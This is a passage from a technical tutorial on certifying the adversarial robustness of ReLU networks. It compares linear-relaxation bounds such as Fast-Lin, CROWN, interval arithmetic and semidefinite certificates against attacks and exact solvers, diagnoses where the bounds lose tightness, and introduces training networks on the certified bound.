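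The number of slopes limits the search. If every hidden neuron had its own slopes in all earlier layers, a network with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons would need on the order of $L^2 d^2$ slopes. Wang and colleagues let the neurons in a layer share slopes, which reduces the number to the order of $L^2 d$. The shared slopes may not be the best for any single neuron, but the search optimises them for their effect on the final margin.

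## Judging the bound on networks trained without it

A certified error of 100% can mean either that the network has an adversarial example close to every test image, or that it is robust on most images but the bound is too loose to prove it. In the first case, no method could certify the network.

The running example fails in both ways, at different radii. At $\epsilon = 1$, Fast-Lin's bound on margin B is $-0.25$ although the true minimum is 0.5, so the failure is due to a loose bound. At $\epsilon = 1.3$, the bound is $-1.15$ and the true minimum is $-0.1$. The input $(1.3, 0)$ is a real adversarial example, because both units output 1.8 there and the margin is $3.5 - 3.6 = -0.1$.

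### Bracketing the true error

Let $R$ be the network's true worst-case error at a given $\epsilon$, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some permitted change. An attack gives a lower limit on $R$, and the certified error $C$ is an upper limit.

An exact solver finds $R$ itself if it finishes on every image. If it runs out of time on some of them, it still gives limits $L \le R \le U$, where $L$ counts the images with a known adversarial example and $U$ adds the undecided ones. A sound method never certifies an image that has an adversarial example. The uncertified images are therefore the non-robust ones, which make up the share $R$, and the robust ones that the method missed. The missed share is $C - R$, so

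$$C - U \;\le\; \text{robust but uncertified} \;\le\; C - L.$$

If $C - U$ is large, the bound is certainly loose. If $L$ is close to $C$, the network is about as fragile as the certified error suggests.

### A network that really is fragile

Wong and Kolter compared normally trained networks with networks trained to minimise their certified bound. They used MNIST, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), sensor recordings of human activities (HAR) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks in a single step, while PGD takes many.

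| Dataset and ε | Training | Test error | FGSM error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | normal | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | on the bound | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | normal | 9.36% | 77.98% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | on the bound | 21.73% | 31.25% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | normal | 4.95% | 60.57% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
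| HAR, 0.05 | on the bound | 7.80% | 21.49% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | normal | 16.01% | 62.21% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | on the bound | 20.38% | 33.28% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The normally trained digit classifier has a true robust error of at least 81.68%, and its certified bound is 100%. At most 18.32% of the images can be robust but uncertified, so most of the bound reflects real errors by the network. For the network trained on the bound, the true robust error lies between 4.11% and 5.82%, so the bound is too high by at most 1.71 percentage points.

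This diagnosis depends on the strength of the attack. With FGSM alone, half of the digits would have seemed possibly robust, and one might have blamed the bound for failing to certify them, but PGD found adversarial examples for most of them.

The normal HAR network has a certified error of 81.56%, which is hardly better than 100%. The dataset has six activities, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would have about the same error.

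The bound on the normally trained digit classifier is vacuous at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but not at much smaller $\epsilon$. Wong and Kolter also computed a certified radius for each test image. For correctly classified images, the radius was around 0.007, or nearly two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For the network trained on the bound, it was about 0.1, the $\epsilon$ used in training.

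The same dependence on $\epsilon$ appeared in untrained networks with random weights, two inputs and two outputs, which are small enough for their output sets to be plotted. The set of outputs that the relaxation allows nearly coincided with the set that the network can produce at $\epsilon = 0.05$, but was much larger at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

### What an exact solver adds

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, which proved the single-neuron barrier, also measured how far that barrier lies from the truth. The study compared three kinds of upper limit on the error:

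- **Greedy dual:** Wong and Kolter's certificate with its fixed slopes, which equals Fast-Lin's bound.
- **Full programme:** the single-neuron barrier itself, computed with a linear programming solver.
- **Exact solver:** a mixed-integer programme, which adds an on-or-off variable for each unstable neuron, with a time limit of 3,600 seconds.

The experiments involved around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 CPU-years, mainly because of the full programme.

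The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact column gives a range where the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Training and ε | Test error | PGD error | Exact solver | Full programme | Greedy dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Normal, 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
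| Normal, 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| On the bound, 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the bound, 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network, the greedy dual leaves 71.34% of the images uncertified, but at most 34.37% have an adversarial example, so it fails to certify at least 37% of all images that are in fact robust. The full programme still fails on at least 27%, and no method that relaxes each neuron separately can certify those. Better slopes could certify at most about another 10% of all images.

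Normal training does not always make the bound vacuous. For the normally trained network at $\epsilon = 0.02$, the greedy dual certifies almost 65% of the images, while the exact solver certifies over 86%. For the network trained on the bound at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the greedy dual misses fewer than 4%.

The full programme gives almost the same certified error for two networks in the table: 61.59% for the adversarially trained one at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 60.17% for the bound-trained one at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The adversarially trained network's true error is at most 34.37%, so much of its certified error comes from the relaxation. The bound-trained network's true error is 59.85%, so its certified error is nearly exact. That network is poor, misclassifying 39% of unaltered digits.

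For the normally trained network at $\epsilon = 0.05$, the certified error is near 100%, and the exact solver cannot determine exactly how much of this is due to a loose bound. At least 53% of the images have an adversarial example, but the solver runs out of time on about another 41%, which may or may not be robust. The true error should therefore be reported as a range, from 53% to about 94%.

PGD came within 3 percentage points of the exact solver's lower limit in every row. This suggests that a strong attack is a fair substitute for the lower limit on small networks like these when an exact solver is too slow, but it cannot replace the upper limit.

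### The same comparison in radii

The study also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbation at which a PGD attack succeeded, using ten images from each dataset. On normally and adversarially trained digit classifiers, this perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. That range is consistent with the results for the full linear programme, but the median gaps reported for the greedy dual imply a ratio of about 6.5 on two of the deeper networks.

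A small convolutional digit classifier shows what the training changes:

| Training | Greedy dual radius | Full programme radius | PGD perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Adversarial | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| On the bound | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 |

Adversarial training raised the mean certified radius about fivefold, even though it never uses the bound. The mean radius is still below 0.1, the $\epsilon$ used in that training, so reporting only the certified error at 0.1 would hide most of the improvement.

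The ratio between the two radii does not measure usefulness either. On CIFAR-10, the greedy dual's ratio for a small convolutional network was about 2 after either normal training or training on the bound, but training on the bound raised the mean certified radius from 0.0075 to 0.067. Small differences between networks mean little because each dataset had only ten images. Ratios to an attack's perturbation are again only upper limits on how loose the bound is.

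### A robust network that the linear programme cannot certify

A second certifier can show that a bound is loose even when no exact solver finishes. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) proposed a relaxation that constrains products of neurons' values, so it is not subject to the single-neuron barrier.

They tested three certifiers on three digit classifiers at $\epsilon = 0.1$, using the same 1,000 random test images each time. Two of the classifiers had one hidden layer of 500 units. One of these was trained with a penalty on a bound on the network's gradient, and the other with Wong and Kolter's bound. The third classifier had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was adversarially trained with PGD. The table shows the PGD error, then the share of images that each method failed to certify.

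| Method | Trained on gradient bound | Trained on Wong and Kolter's bound | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite certificate | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear programme | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient certificate | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

For the adversarially trained network, unlike for Wong and Kolter's normal digit classifier, the 100% error bound is due almost entirely to the looseness of the bound rather than to the network's vulnerability. The linear programme certifies none of the images, but the semidefinite certificate proves that the network is robust on at least 82% of them.

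However, that figure does not show the linear programme at its best. Raghunathan and colleagues used interval arithmetic to bound the pre-activations of the deeper layers, so that both relaxations would start from the same limits. Fast-Lin's layer-by-layer bounds are often tighter, and with them the linear programme might have certified some images.

This problem does not arise for the network trained on the gradient bound. It has one hidden layer, so interval arithmetic gives exact pre-activation bounds, and the linear programme's 97% is therefore the single-neuron barrier. The semidefinite certificate shows that at least 77% of the images are robust even though no single-neuron relaxation can certify them.

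Another measurement casts doubt on the size of this gap. The 22-CPU-year study tested a classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units that appears to be the same network, although the paper lists it as adversarially trained. Its full linear programme left only 60.14% of the test set uncertified. Two exact solutions of the same programme should agree, and a sample of 1,000 images cannot explain a difference of 37 percentage points. One possible cause is that the two measurements treated black pixels differently. Brightness cannot fall below zero, so cutting the ball off at zero halves its width on a digit's black background. Both figures are far above the 20% that the semidefinite method leaves uncertified, so the bound is loose on this network whichever is correct.

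The gradient certificate also does poorly on the network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, leaving 93% uncertified. Bounds from linear programmes are therefore not the only ones that can give poor results on a network trained for a different certificate.

Raghunathan and colleagues also examined the images that their own method could not certify. After the PGD attack, the closest rival class scored on average 1.2 below the correct class on these images, compared with 4.5 below on the certified ones. A small margin suggests that a stronger attack might succeed, so the network may really be fragile on some of these images. Their method gave a better diagnosis than the linear programme, but took around 25 minutes per image compared with 5.

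### Recent measurements

Plain CROWN can still give useful bounds on a network trained without it. *Veriphi* (2026) applied it to an adversarially trained digit classifier at $\epsilon = 0.08$ and certified 62% of 512 images in an average of 0.18 seconds. Alpha-CROWN, which searches for the slopes, certified 65%. Beta-CROWN, which can also split unstable neurons into on and off cases, did no better.

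*Veriphi* concludes that tighter bounds may not be worth the extra computation. But no bound can certify an image that has an adversarial example. In another test on digits, at $\epsilon = 0.1$, attacks found adversarial examples for 40% of the images. If that was the same network, many of the 35% left uncertified at $\epsilon = 0.08$ may have adversarial examples, and the small gain from tighter bounds would be weak evidence of how tight the bounds are.

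Other adversarially trained networks give much worse results. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods for certifiable networks, includes a digit classifier trained with PGD that classified 98.97% of images correctly under attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and certified none of them. A classifier trained with interval bounds was about as accurate under attack, at 98.27%, but the verifier certified 98.26% of images.

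The benchmark lists the first network's certified accuracy as about zero, but ten images are weak evidence for that. If the images are typical, certification failing on all ten is compatible at the 95% level with a certifiable share as high as 26%, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives firmer figures for colour photographs. It compares adversarially trained networks with networks of the same architecture trained partly on certified bounds. De Palma measured accuracy under attack on the whole test set with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. He then tried to certify the first 500 images with a branch and bound verifier based on CROWN-type bounds, allowing up to 600 seconds for each. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are reduced versions of ImageNet.

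| Dataset and ε | Adversarial training: correct under attack | Adversarial training: certified | Partly on bounds: correct under attack | Partly on bounds: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 1.2% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 0.0% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.4% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.34% | 0.0% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

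Branch and bound starts from bounds like CROWN's and improves them, so plain CROWN is unlikely to have certified more of these images. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at $2/255$, the attack results suggest a true error of at least about 27%, while the certified error is 98.8%. The similar results under attack make looseness the more likely explanation for most of that gap, but they do not prove it, because nobody has an exact answer or a second certificate for the remaining images.

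In the TinyImageNet row, the verifier certified 32.6% of images, although the network was correct on only 32.30% under attack. This is possible because the attack covered the whole test set and the verifier covered only the first 500 images. On the same images, certified accuracy could not be higher, since a sound certificate rules out a successful attack. Results on such a subset can differ much more from those on the full set. On ImageNet64, De Palma reports an average certified accuracy of 14.12% over the full validation set for this way of training, compared with 5.6% in the table.

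*SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows directly that the usual bounds are loose for $\ell_2$ perturbations. It combines linear bound propagation with semidefinite constraints. On the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, it certified a share close to PGD's upper limit for most of the networks tested, whereas alpha-CROWN certified a far smaller share. Since SDP-CROWN's certificates are valid, those networks were robust on many images that alpha-CROWN failed to certify.

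Network size may explain some of the variation between these studies. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, exact methods worked well on small models but were too slow for larger ones. Linear relaxations usually did best on the larger models, though their results remained far below the upper bound from PGD.

### How to read a reported certified error

1. **Check what the number covers.** Note the norm, $\epsilon$, the number of test images and how the verifier obtained its pre-activation bounds. Convert certified accuracy to certified error by subtracting it from 100%, and compare the result with the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.
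2. **Find the error under a strong attack on the same images.** If it is close to the certified error, the bound is nearly tight and the network is responsible for most of the failures. A single-step attack is not enough.
3. **If the two are far apart, look for an exact solver or a different certifier.** Subtract its upper limit on the error from the certified error. The difference is the smallest share of images on which the original bound is too loose.
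4. **Leave undecided images undecided.** If every verifier fails or runs out of time, report the range between the attack error and the lowest certified error. A small margin after the attack is a reason to try a stronger one.
5. **Look at smaller perturbations.** The certified radii show where the bound starts to be informative, which a single certified error of 100% cannot.

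## Finding where the bound loses tightness

Comparing a certified error with the result of an attack or an exact solver can show that a bound is loose, but not which neurons make it loose. Fast-Lin's formula helps to find them. Each unstable neuron adds an adversary that the real network does not have, and these adversaries cause all of the looseness, so the bound is exact if no neuron is unstable.

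### The reach of one adversary

The adversary at an unstable neuron can add an offset of at most $s = -ul/(u-l)$. If the combined weight $a$ of the paths from the neuron to the margin is negative, the adversary lowers the bound by $|a|\,s$. If $a$ is positive, the adversary adds nothing, but the bound can still be loose because the lower line is below the ReLU everywhere except at $z = 0$.

To see what determines the reach, write the neuron's limits as $l = c - w$ and $u = c + w$. The neuron is unstable when $|c| < w$, and then

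$$s = \frac{w^2 - c^2}{2w}.$$

In the first layer $w$ is proportional to $\epsilon$, so a larger $\epsilon$ does damage in two ways. It lengthens the reach of each unstable neuron, and it makes more neurons unstable. Suppose that a layer has about $p$ neurons per unit of $c$ near zero. Their total reach is

$$\int_{-w}^{w} p\,\frac{w^2 - c^2}{2w}\,dc = \tfrac{2}{3}\,p\,w^2.$$

Multiplying $\epsilon$ by five therefore multiplies the first layer's total reach by about 25, but the input adversary's effect by only about five. This fits Wong and Kolter's plots of random networks, where they found the relaxation nearly exact at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and much too large at 0.25. They gave the same two reasons for this.

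### Growth from layer to layer

The reach in a deeper layer depends on limits that earlier adversaries have already widened. Subtracting Fast-Lin's formula for $l$ from its formula for $u$ gives the width of a neuron's range in layer $k$:

$$u_j - l_j = 2\epsilon\,\|M_{j,:}^{(k,0)}\|_q + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\sum_r s_r^{(i)}\,\big|M_{j,r}^{(k,i)}\big|.$$

The earlier reaches enter the bound with absolute values, so it leaves out the partial cancellation that occurs in the real network between changes arriving through positive and negative weights.

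A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let every layer have $n$ neurons and random Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance $2/n$, a common choice that keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. The average absolute weight is then $2/\sqrt{\pi n}$. Adding up $n$ such weights, multiplying by the average reach $\bar s_k$ (counting stable neurons as zero) and halving the result gives the new contribution to the half-width:

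$$w_{k+1} \approx \sqrt{2 q_k}\;w_k + \sqrt{n/\pi}\;\bar s_k.$$

Here $q_k$ is the average squared slope in layer $k$. The first term carries forward the existing width, and its factor is slightly below 1 as long as few neurons are unstable. The table applies this formula to layers whose values of $c$ follow a standard normal distribution, and shows the half-width with the share of unstable neurons in brackets.

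| Neurons per layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 (4%) | 0.053 (4%) | 0.057 (5%) | 0.062 (5%) |
| 1,000 | 0.05 (4%) | 0.062 (5%) | 0.079 (6%) | 0.108 (9%) |
| 100 | 0.25 (20%) | 0.33 (26%) | 0.49 (37%) | 0.80 (58%) |
| 1,000 | 0.25 (20%) | 0.54 (41%) | 1.8 (93%) | 13 (100%) |

If the starting range is five times as wide, the fourth layer's range is 13 times as wide with 100 neurons per layer, and over 120 times as wide with 1,000. Wider ranges make more neurons unstable, which widens the next layer's ranges further. Once almost every neuron is unstable, $\bar s_k$ is about $w_k/2$ and the half-width grows by a factor of about $0.7 + 0.28\sqrt{n}$ per layer, so it then grows exponentially with depth. Trained weights are not random, and the values of $c$ would spread out as the ranges widen, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict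 the bound for any particular network.

Tang (2022) proved in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* that, for any weights, the gap between the true minimum and a bound from parallel lines is at most the sum of $|a_j|\,s_j$ over the unstable neurons. For margin B at $\epsilon = 1$, this limit is 1.875, while the actual gap is 0.75.

Tang also studied how an error in the first layer changes with depth in networks where every weight equals $n^{-p}$ and there are no biases, so only the first layer can contain unstable neurons. Each later layer multiplies the error by $n^{1-p}$, so the error vanishes with depth if $p > 1$ and grows without limit if $p < 1$. But the real outputs grow or shrink by the same factor, so the error does not grow relative to them. The growth in the table is more harmful because real signals in those networks keep their size.

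### A random network and its intervals

Interval arithmetic takes absolute values at every neuron, stable or not. Wong and Kolter compared its bounds with the true output ranges of a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, at $\epsilon = 0.05$. They could find the true ranges by covering the input square densely, because the network had only two inputs.

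| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 1.81 to 1.85 | −1.33 to −1.29 |
| Layerwise intervals | −11.68 to 13.47 | −16.36 to 11.48 |

The convex bound followed the true ranges closely, but the intervals were more than 600 times too wide. If the first output belongs to the correct class, its margin over the second is at least 3.10, but the intervals give a lower bound of only $-23.16$. Wong and Kolter call such bounds "essentially vacuous".

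*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains this kind of loss using networks without ReLUs. For two linear layers, the exact half-widths of the outputs are $|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}|\,\epsilon$, where the absolute value is taken entry by entry and $\epsilon$ stands for a vector with that value in every entry. Interval arithmetic gives $|W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}|\,\epsilon$, which leaves out all cancellation between paths of opposite sign. With random Gaussian weights and $n$ hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected exact half-width to the expected interval half-width falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and is about 0.056 for $n = 500$. The ratio also falls exponentially with depth.

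Fast-Lin is exact on the same linear networks because it takes absolute values only for the input change and for the paths that start at unstable neurons. But an implementation that uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers to save time makes $l$ and $u$ looser, so this is worth checking first when a bound is unexpectedly poor. As *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes, tighter pre-activation bounds leave fewer robust inputs uncertified.

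### Three causes of the loss

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* lists three causes of looseness in methods that relax each neuron separately.

One source of looseness is that the limits $l$ and $u$ bound each neuron in a layer separately. In the running example at $\epsilon = 1$, each hidden unit can receive any value from $-1.5$ to $2.5$, so the limits allow a square of pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ with area 16. The inputs actually produce only a tilted square inside it, with corners $(2.5, 0.5)$, $(0.5, 2.5)$, $(-1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -1.5)$ and area 8. The bound on margin B fails because the relaxation allows mixtures that include the pair $(2.5, 2.5)$, which no input produces. A relaxation built on the tilted square could mix only pairs that inputs can produce, whose outputs add up to at most 3, and would give the exact bound of 0.5.

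The bound also loses tightness through recursion, because loose limits in one layer widen those in the next. This can be a serious problem in very deep or recurrent networks. Carrying the lines further back does not always help. Tang constructs networks in which lines that go back to the input give an arbitrarily worse bound than lines that stop at a hidden layer and use its interval limits.

The remaining cause is the gap between the ReLU and its relaxation at each unstable neuron. This gap alone may not loosen the bound. All three corners of the triangle lie on the ReLU's graph, and a linear function over the triangle takes its minimum at a corner, so if a margin depends on the input through a single hidden neuron with exact limits, the best slope gives the exact bound. Fast-Lin can lose tightness even in this case, because two corners of its parallelogram are off the graph. With several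 neurons, there may be no single input that puts all of them at the required corners, so this cause overlaps with the neglected correlations.

The same study suggests a way to separate the effects in a given network. Besides the greedy dual and the full linear programme, it includes an intermediate version that solves the programme exactly for the margin but takes the hidden layers' limits from the greedy method. The improvement from the greedy dual to the intermediate version measures the loss from the slopes used for the margin, and the further improvement to the full programme measures the loss from the hidden limits. No single-neuron method can avoid the remaining loss. Two margins from the running example give opposite results. The margin of the network with a second hidden layer is $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(A) - \mathrm{ReLU}(A-1) - 0.5$.

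| Calculation at ε = 1 | Margin B | Margin F |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | −0.25 | −0.325 |
| Linear programme with Fast-Lin's limits | −0.25 | −0.207 |
| Linear programme with the tightest limits | −0.25 | 0.3 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For margin F, most of the loss comes from the hidden limits, and better slopes would recover the rest. For margin B, all of the loss comes from treating the two neurons separately. In the study's experiments, including those on randomly initialised networks, neither version of the programme came close to closing the gap between the greedy dual and the PGD attack.

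### When the bound is exact

Solving these programmes is slow. Zhu and colleagues give a test that needs only one extra run of the network. Let $\hat x$ be the input at which the linearised network reaches its minimum. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it differs from $x_0$ by $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, against the sign of that coordinate's coefficient. Run the real network on $\hat x$ and record the value $z$ that enters each unstable neuron. Their Proposition 1 states that the bound is exact if every unstable neuron satisfies the condition for its worst offset:

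- If the worst offset is 0, then $z = 0$.
- If the worst offset is $s$, then $z = l$ or $z = u$.

Fast-Lin's bound is tight if, at the input that minimises the linearised margin, every unstable neuron is at a point where the line used for it, lower or upper, meets the ReLU. Given this input, the real and linearised networks have the same first-layer sums. Their outputs from that layer also match, because stable neurons behave identically in both networks and unstable ones are at points where the line equals the ReLU. The next layer therefore receives the same values, and the argument repeats through to the margin. The real network thus attains the relaxed minimum at this input, so the true minimum can't be higher. The relaxed minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so the two are equal.

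The condition is also sufficient for CROWN, but not necessary. CROWN's lower line equals the ReLU on one whole side of zero, so a neuron on that side causes no error even if $z$ is not zero.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the condition with a network that computes $x_2 - |x_1|$ as

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

Take $x_0 = (0.1, 0.42)$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The two units that receive $x_2$ and $-x_2$ are stable. The other two are unstable, with limits $(-0.1, 0.3)$ and $(-0.3, 0.1)$, slopes 0.75 and 0.25, and a reach of 0.075 each. The linearised network's coefficients for the input are $(-0.5, 1)$, so its worst input is $(0.3, 0.22)$, and Fast-Lin's bound is

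$$0.37 - 0.2 \times 1.5 - 2 \times 0.075 = -0.08.$$

The real network outputs $0.22 - 0.3 = -0.08$ at the same input, so the bound is exact. The bound is negative because an adversarial example exists.

Margin B also has two unstable neurons, both with negative coefficients, but its bound is 0.75 too low. In Zhu and colleagues' network, raising $x_1$ takes one neuron to its upper limit and the other to its lower limit, both of which are meeting points. In margin B, the two neurons cannot both be at meeting points at the worst input. Counting unstable neurons is therefore not enough to tell whether a bound is loose.

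### Two measures of the distance from exactness

Zhu and colleagues turn the test into two numbers, $d$ and $r$. Here $d$ is the real network's margin at $\hat x$ minus the bound, and is unrelated to the slope $d = u/(u-l)$. The other number, $r$, is the average distance of the unstable neurons' inputs from the meeting points. A neuron whose worst offset is 0 contributes $|z|$ to $r$, and one whose worst offset is $s$ contributes the smaller of $|z - l|$ and $|z - u|$.

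For margin B at $\epsilon = 1$, the worst input has $x_1 = 1$, while $x_2$ has coefficient zero and can take any value. With $x_2 = 0$, both units receive 1.5 and the real margin is 0.5. Hence

$$d = 0.5 - (-0.25) = 0.75, \qquad r = 2.5 - 1.5 = 1.0.$$

Any other permitted $x_2$ gives the same two values. The lower slope $\alpha$ doesn't affect them either, because both neurons use their upper edges.

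For Fast-Lin one can divide $d$ exactly among the neurons. Let $\delta_j$ be the offset that makes the linearised network reproduce neuron $j$'s real output at $\hat x$. Subtracting the bound from the real margin leaves

$$d = \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j\,\delta_j \;+\; \sum_{a_j < 0} |a_j|\,(s_j - \delta_j),$$

where both sums run over unstable neurons. No term is negative, so the largest terms show where the bound loses most. For margin F, $\hat x$ is $(-1, 0)$ and the division is as follows.

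| Unstable neuron | Coefficient | Real input z | Share of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, unit 1 | 0.189 | −0.5 | 0.059 |
| First layer, unit 2 | 0.189 | −0.5 | 0.059 |
| Second layer, the unit receiving A − 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.507 |

The total of 0.625 is the whole gap between Fast-Lin's bound and the true minimum, and one neuron accounts for 81% of it. That neuron contributes so much because its lower limit is loose, which better slopes in the first layer would correct.

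The division between neurons is not always unique. For margin B, each neuron accounts for 0.375 when $x_2 = 0$, but the second accounts for the full 0.75 when $x_2 = 1$, so the looseness cannot be attributed to either neuron alone.

If $d$ is small, the bound is nearly exact, because the true minimum lies between the bound and the real margin at $\hat x$. A large $d$ doesn't necessarily mean the bound is loose, since the real network may have a lower margin at some other input. For margin A with $\alpha = 0$, for example, the bound of 0.8 is exact, but every input coefficient is zero, so the formula for $\hat x$ leaves the input at the centre. The real margin there is 1.8, so $d = 1.0$.

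$d$ weights each neuron by its effect on the margin, while $r$ counts all unstable neurons equally. A network can therefore have a small $d$ even when its hidden values are far from those of the linearised network. Zhu and colleagues found $r$ to be a more effective training penalty than $d$.

### Why ordinary training leaves the looseness uncontrolled

The loss in normal training depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs, and the loss in adversarial training uses its outputs at inputs that an attack finds. Neither loss contains $l$, $u$ or the weights of the paths after unstable neurons. Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different bounds.

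For example, adding two hidden units to margin A, both receiving $x_1$ and with output weights $t$ and $-t$, leaves the margin unchanged at every input because their outputs cancel. But at $\epsilon = 1$ both units are unstable, with limits $-1$ and 1 and a reach of 0.5. The adversary at the unit with weight $-t$ lowers Fast-Lin's bound by $t/2$. For $t = 10$ the bound falls from 0.175 to $-4.825$, while the true minimum stays at 0.8. The bound from the linear programme over the triangles also loosens as $t$ grows, because at $x_1 = 0$ the programme allows the two outputs to differ by 0.5.

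*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves more generally that, for any factor, there is a ReLU network whose output range under single-neuron relaxations exceeds the true range by more than that factor. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink $t$ in the example, but it does not specifically target the paths that loosen the bound.

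Measurements on trained networks support this. Mao and colleagues computed the ratio of exact to interval half-widths for very small input changes on a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. The ratio was 0.001 after PGD training at $\epsilon = 2/255$ and 0.803 after training on interval bounds. In a separate experiment over a wide range of $\epsilon$, PGD training barely changed the ratio. These figures show that adversarial training leaves many paths of opposite sign, whose cancellation is lost wherever a method takes absolute values. They do not measure Fast-Lin's looseness directly, because no neuron is unstable under input changes this small and Fast-Lin would be exact.

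Adversarial training can tighten the bound indirectly, as when it raised the certified radius of a digit classifier about fivefold. But because its loss does not measure how loose the bound is, the amount of tightening varies between networks. This is consistent with the certified accuracies reported for adversarially trained networks, which range from almost zero to 62%.

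## Training a network so that its bound is informative

Ordinary training does not penalise a loose bound, so Wong and Kolter put the bound itself into the loss. Computing the bound takes only sums, products, quotients and choices of the smaller of two numbers, so the software that computes gradients in ordinary training can also compute how each weight affects the bound.

### The robust loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores only through the margins. If $m_i$ is the margin against rival $i$, the loss is

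$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

It falls as any margin rises. Replacing every margin with its certified lower bound $\underline{m}_i$ therefore gives an upper limit on the loss over the whole ball:

$$\max_{x \in \text{ball}} L(x) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big).$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, credit this inequality to Wong and Kolter. The right-hand side is the robust loss, and certified training minimises its average over the training set. If the robust loss of an input is below $\log 2$, or about 0.693, then every $\underline{m}_i$ is positive and the input is certified.

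In the running example at $\epsilon = 1$, the ordinary loss is 0.221 at the centre and at most 0.488 anywhere in the ball. With Fast-Lin's bounds of 0.175 and $-0.25$, the robust loss is 1.139. To see what training does with this number, let the weight of $x_2$ in the hidden layer vary:

$$z_1 = x_1 + w\,x_2 + 0.5, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - w\,x_2 + 0.5.$$

The original network has $w = 1$. Fast-Lin's bound on margin B is now

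$$\underline{B}(w) = 3.5 - \frac{(1.5 + w)(2 + w)}{1 + w}.$$

| w | Fast-Lin, margin A | Fast-Lin, margin B | IBP, margin B | Robust loss (Fast-Lin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | −0.25 | −1.5 | 1.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.167 | −0.5 | 1.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.959 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.939 |

The true minima of the two margins are 0.8 and 0.5 in every row. At $w = 0.5$ the network is exactly as robust at this input as before, but Fast-Lin can now prove it. Normal training does not push $w$ down, because $w$ has no effect at the centre. Adversarial training does not either, because the worst inputs have $x_1 = 1$, where the effects of $x_2$ on the two units cancel. The robust loss, however, has a gradient of 0.34 with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$, so gradient descent shrinks the weight.

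The same gradient would eventually remove $x_2$ from the network. But if another training image can't be classified correctly without $x_2$, the loss on that image pushes $w$ back up, and training ends at a value of $w$ that balances the two. Certified training regularises the network in this way, which is also why it reduces clean accuracy.

### Increasing ε gradually

An untrained network's bound is usually too loose to be informative at the final $\epsilon$, because the slack that the relaxation allows at unstable neurons grows faster than $\epsilon$ and compounds from layer to layer. Training therefore starts with a small $\epsilon$. Wong and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 20 passes through the MNIST training set. In the running example, both hidden units are stable up to $\epsilon = 0.25$, so each margin bound is exact up to that point and gradually loosens beyond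 it.

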